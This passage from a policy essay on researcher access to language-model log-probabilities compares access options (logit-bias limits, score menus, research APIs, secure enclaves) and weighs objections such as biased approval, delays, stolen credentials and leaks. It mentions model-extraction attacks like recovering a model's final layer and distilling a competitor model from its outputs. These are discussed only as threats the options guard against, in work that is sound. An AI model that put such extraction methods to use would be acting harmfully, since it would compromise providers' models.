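| No log-probabilities with logit bias | Each feature separately | Recovering the last layer, by making it more expensive | Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Scores for named tokens | Classifiers with many labels, rating scales | Little, unless all users share a short menu | Bucknall and Trager, vLLM; no known proposal for a shared menu |
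| Rounded average for long texts | Bits per byte, loss tests on documents | Measuring individual tokens | No known proposal |
| Research API | All uses, for approved projects | Extraction by everyone without approval | Bucknall and Trager |
| Secure enclave | Tests agreed in advance | Collecting the underlying log-probabilities | Charnock and colleagues, for deeper access in general |

None of these options stops a competitor from training a student model on generated text.

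### Objections to approving users

A provider that decides which researchers get access could choose its own critics. It might reject a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it, and outsiders might never learn why. Permission can also affect what researchers publish, as the research on extraction shows. Carlini and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI's permission, withheld the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at the company's request, while Finlayson and colleagues, who used ordinary API access, published their estimate of it.

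An independent board would help, although a company that appoints the board could still influence it. Bucknall and Trager also suggest that an outside organisation manage access to several companies' models, but warn that this could make research harder to enter or give leading companies more power. Even a fair board might choose badly, because giving priority to certain kinds of expertise could exclude useful work that nobody foresaw (*Beyond Release*, 2025). Keeping a basic set of log-probabilities available to all customers would allow some research without anyone's approval.

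Approval can also be slow. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol, so a researcher who waited a month for access might end up studying an outdated model. Bucknall and Trager's proposal to keep older models available would at least let the project continue. Providers could also approve simple requests automatically, so that the board only reviews riskier ones, such as full-vocabulary access.

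Some delays come from the researcher's own institution. Lavinda received a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team and asked her university whether students could use it. The university's system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive answer. A faster decision by the provider would not have shortened this delay.

Copiers could pose as researchers, just as they have used fraudulent accounts to reach ordinary APIs. Checking a few hundred applicants is easier than checking millions of customers, but attackers can also steal a real researcher's login. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens from a chatbot called Drift and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. A quota for each project would limit what an impostor could collect, and accounts that expire automatically would stop old logins from working.

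Approved users may also leak what they receive. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Sharing log-probabilities through an API is less dangerous because the provider keeps the weights and can close an account as soon as it discovers a leak. But it can't recall log-probabilities that someone has already copied. A published map of a model's output space would remain useful until the provider changed the last layer.
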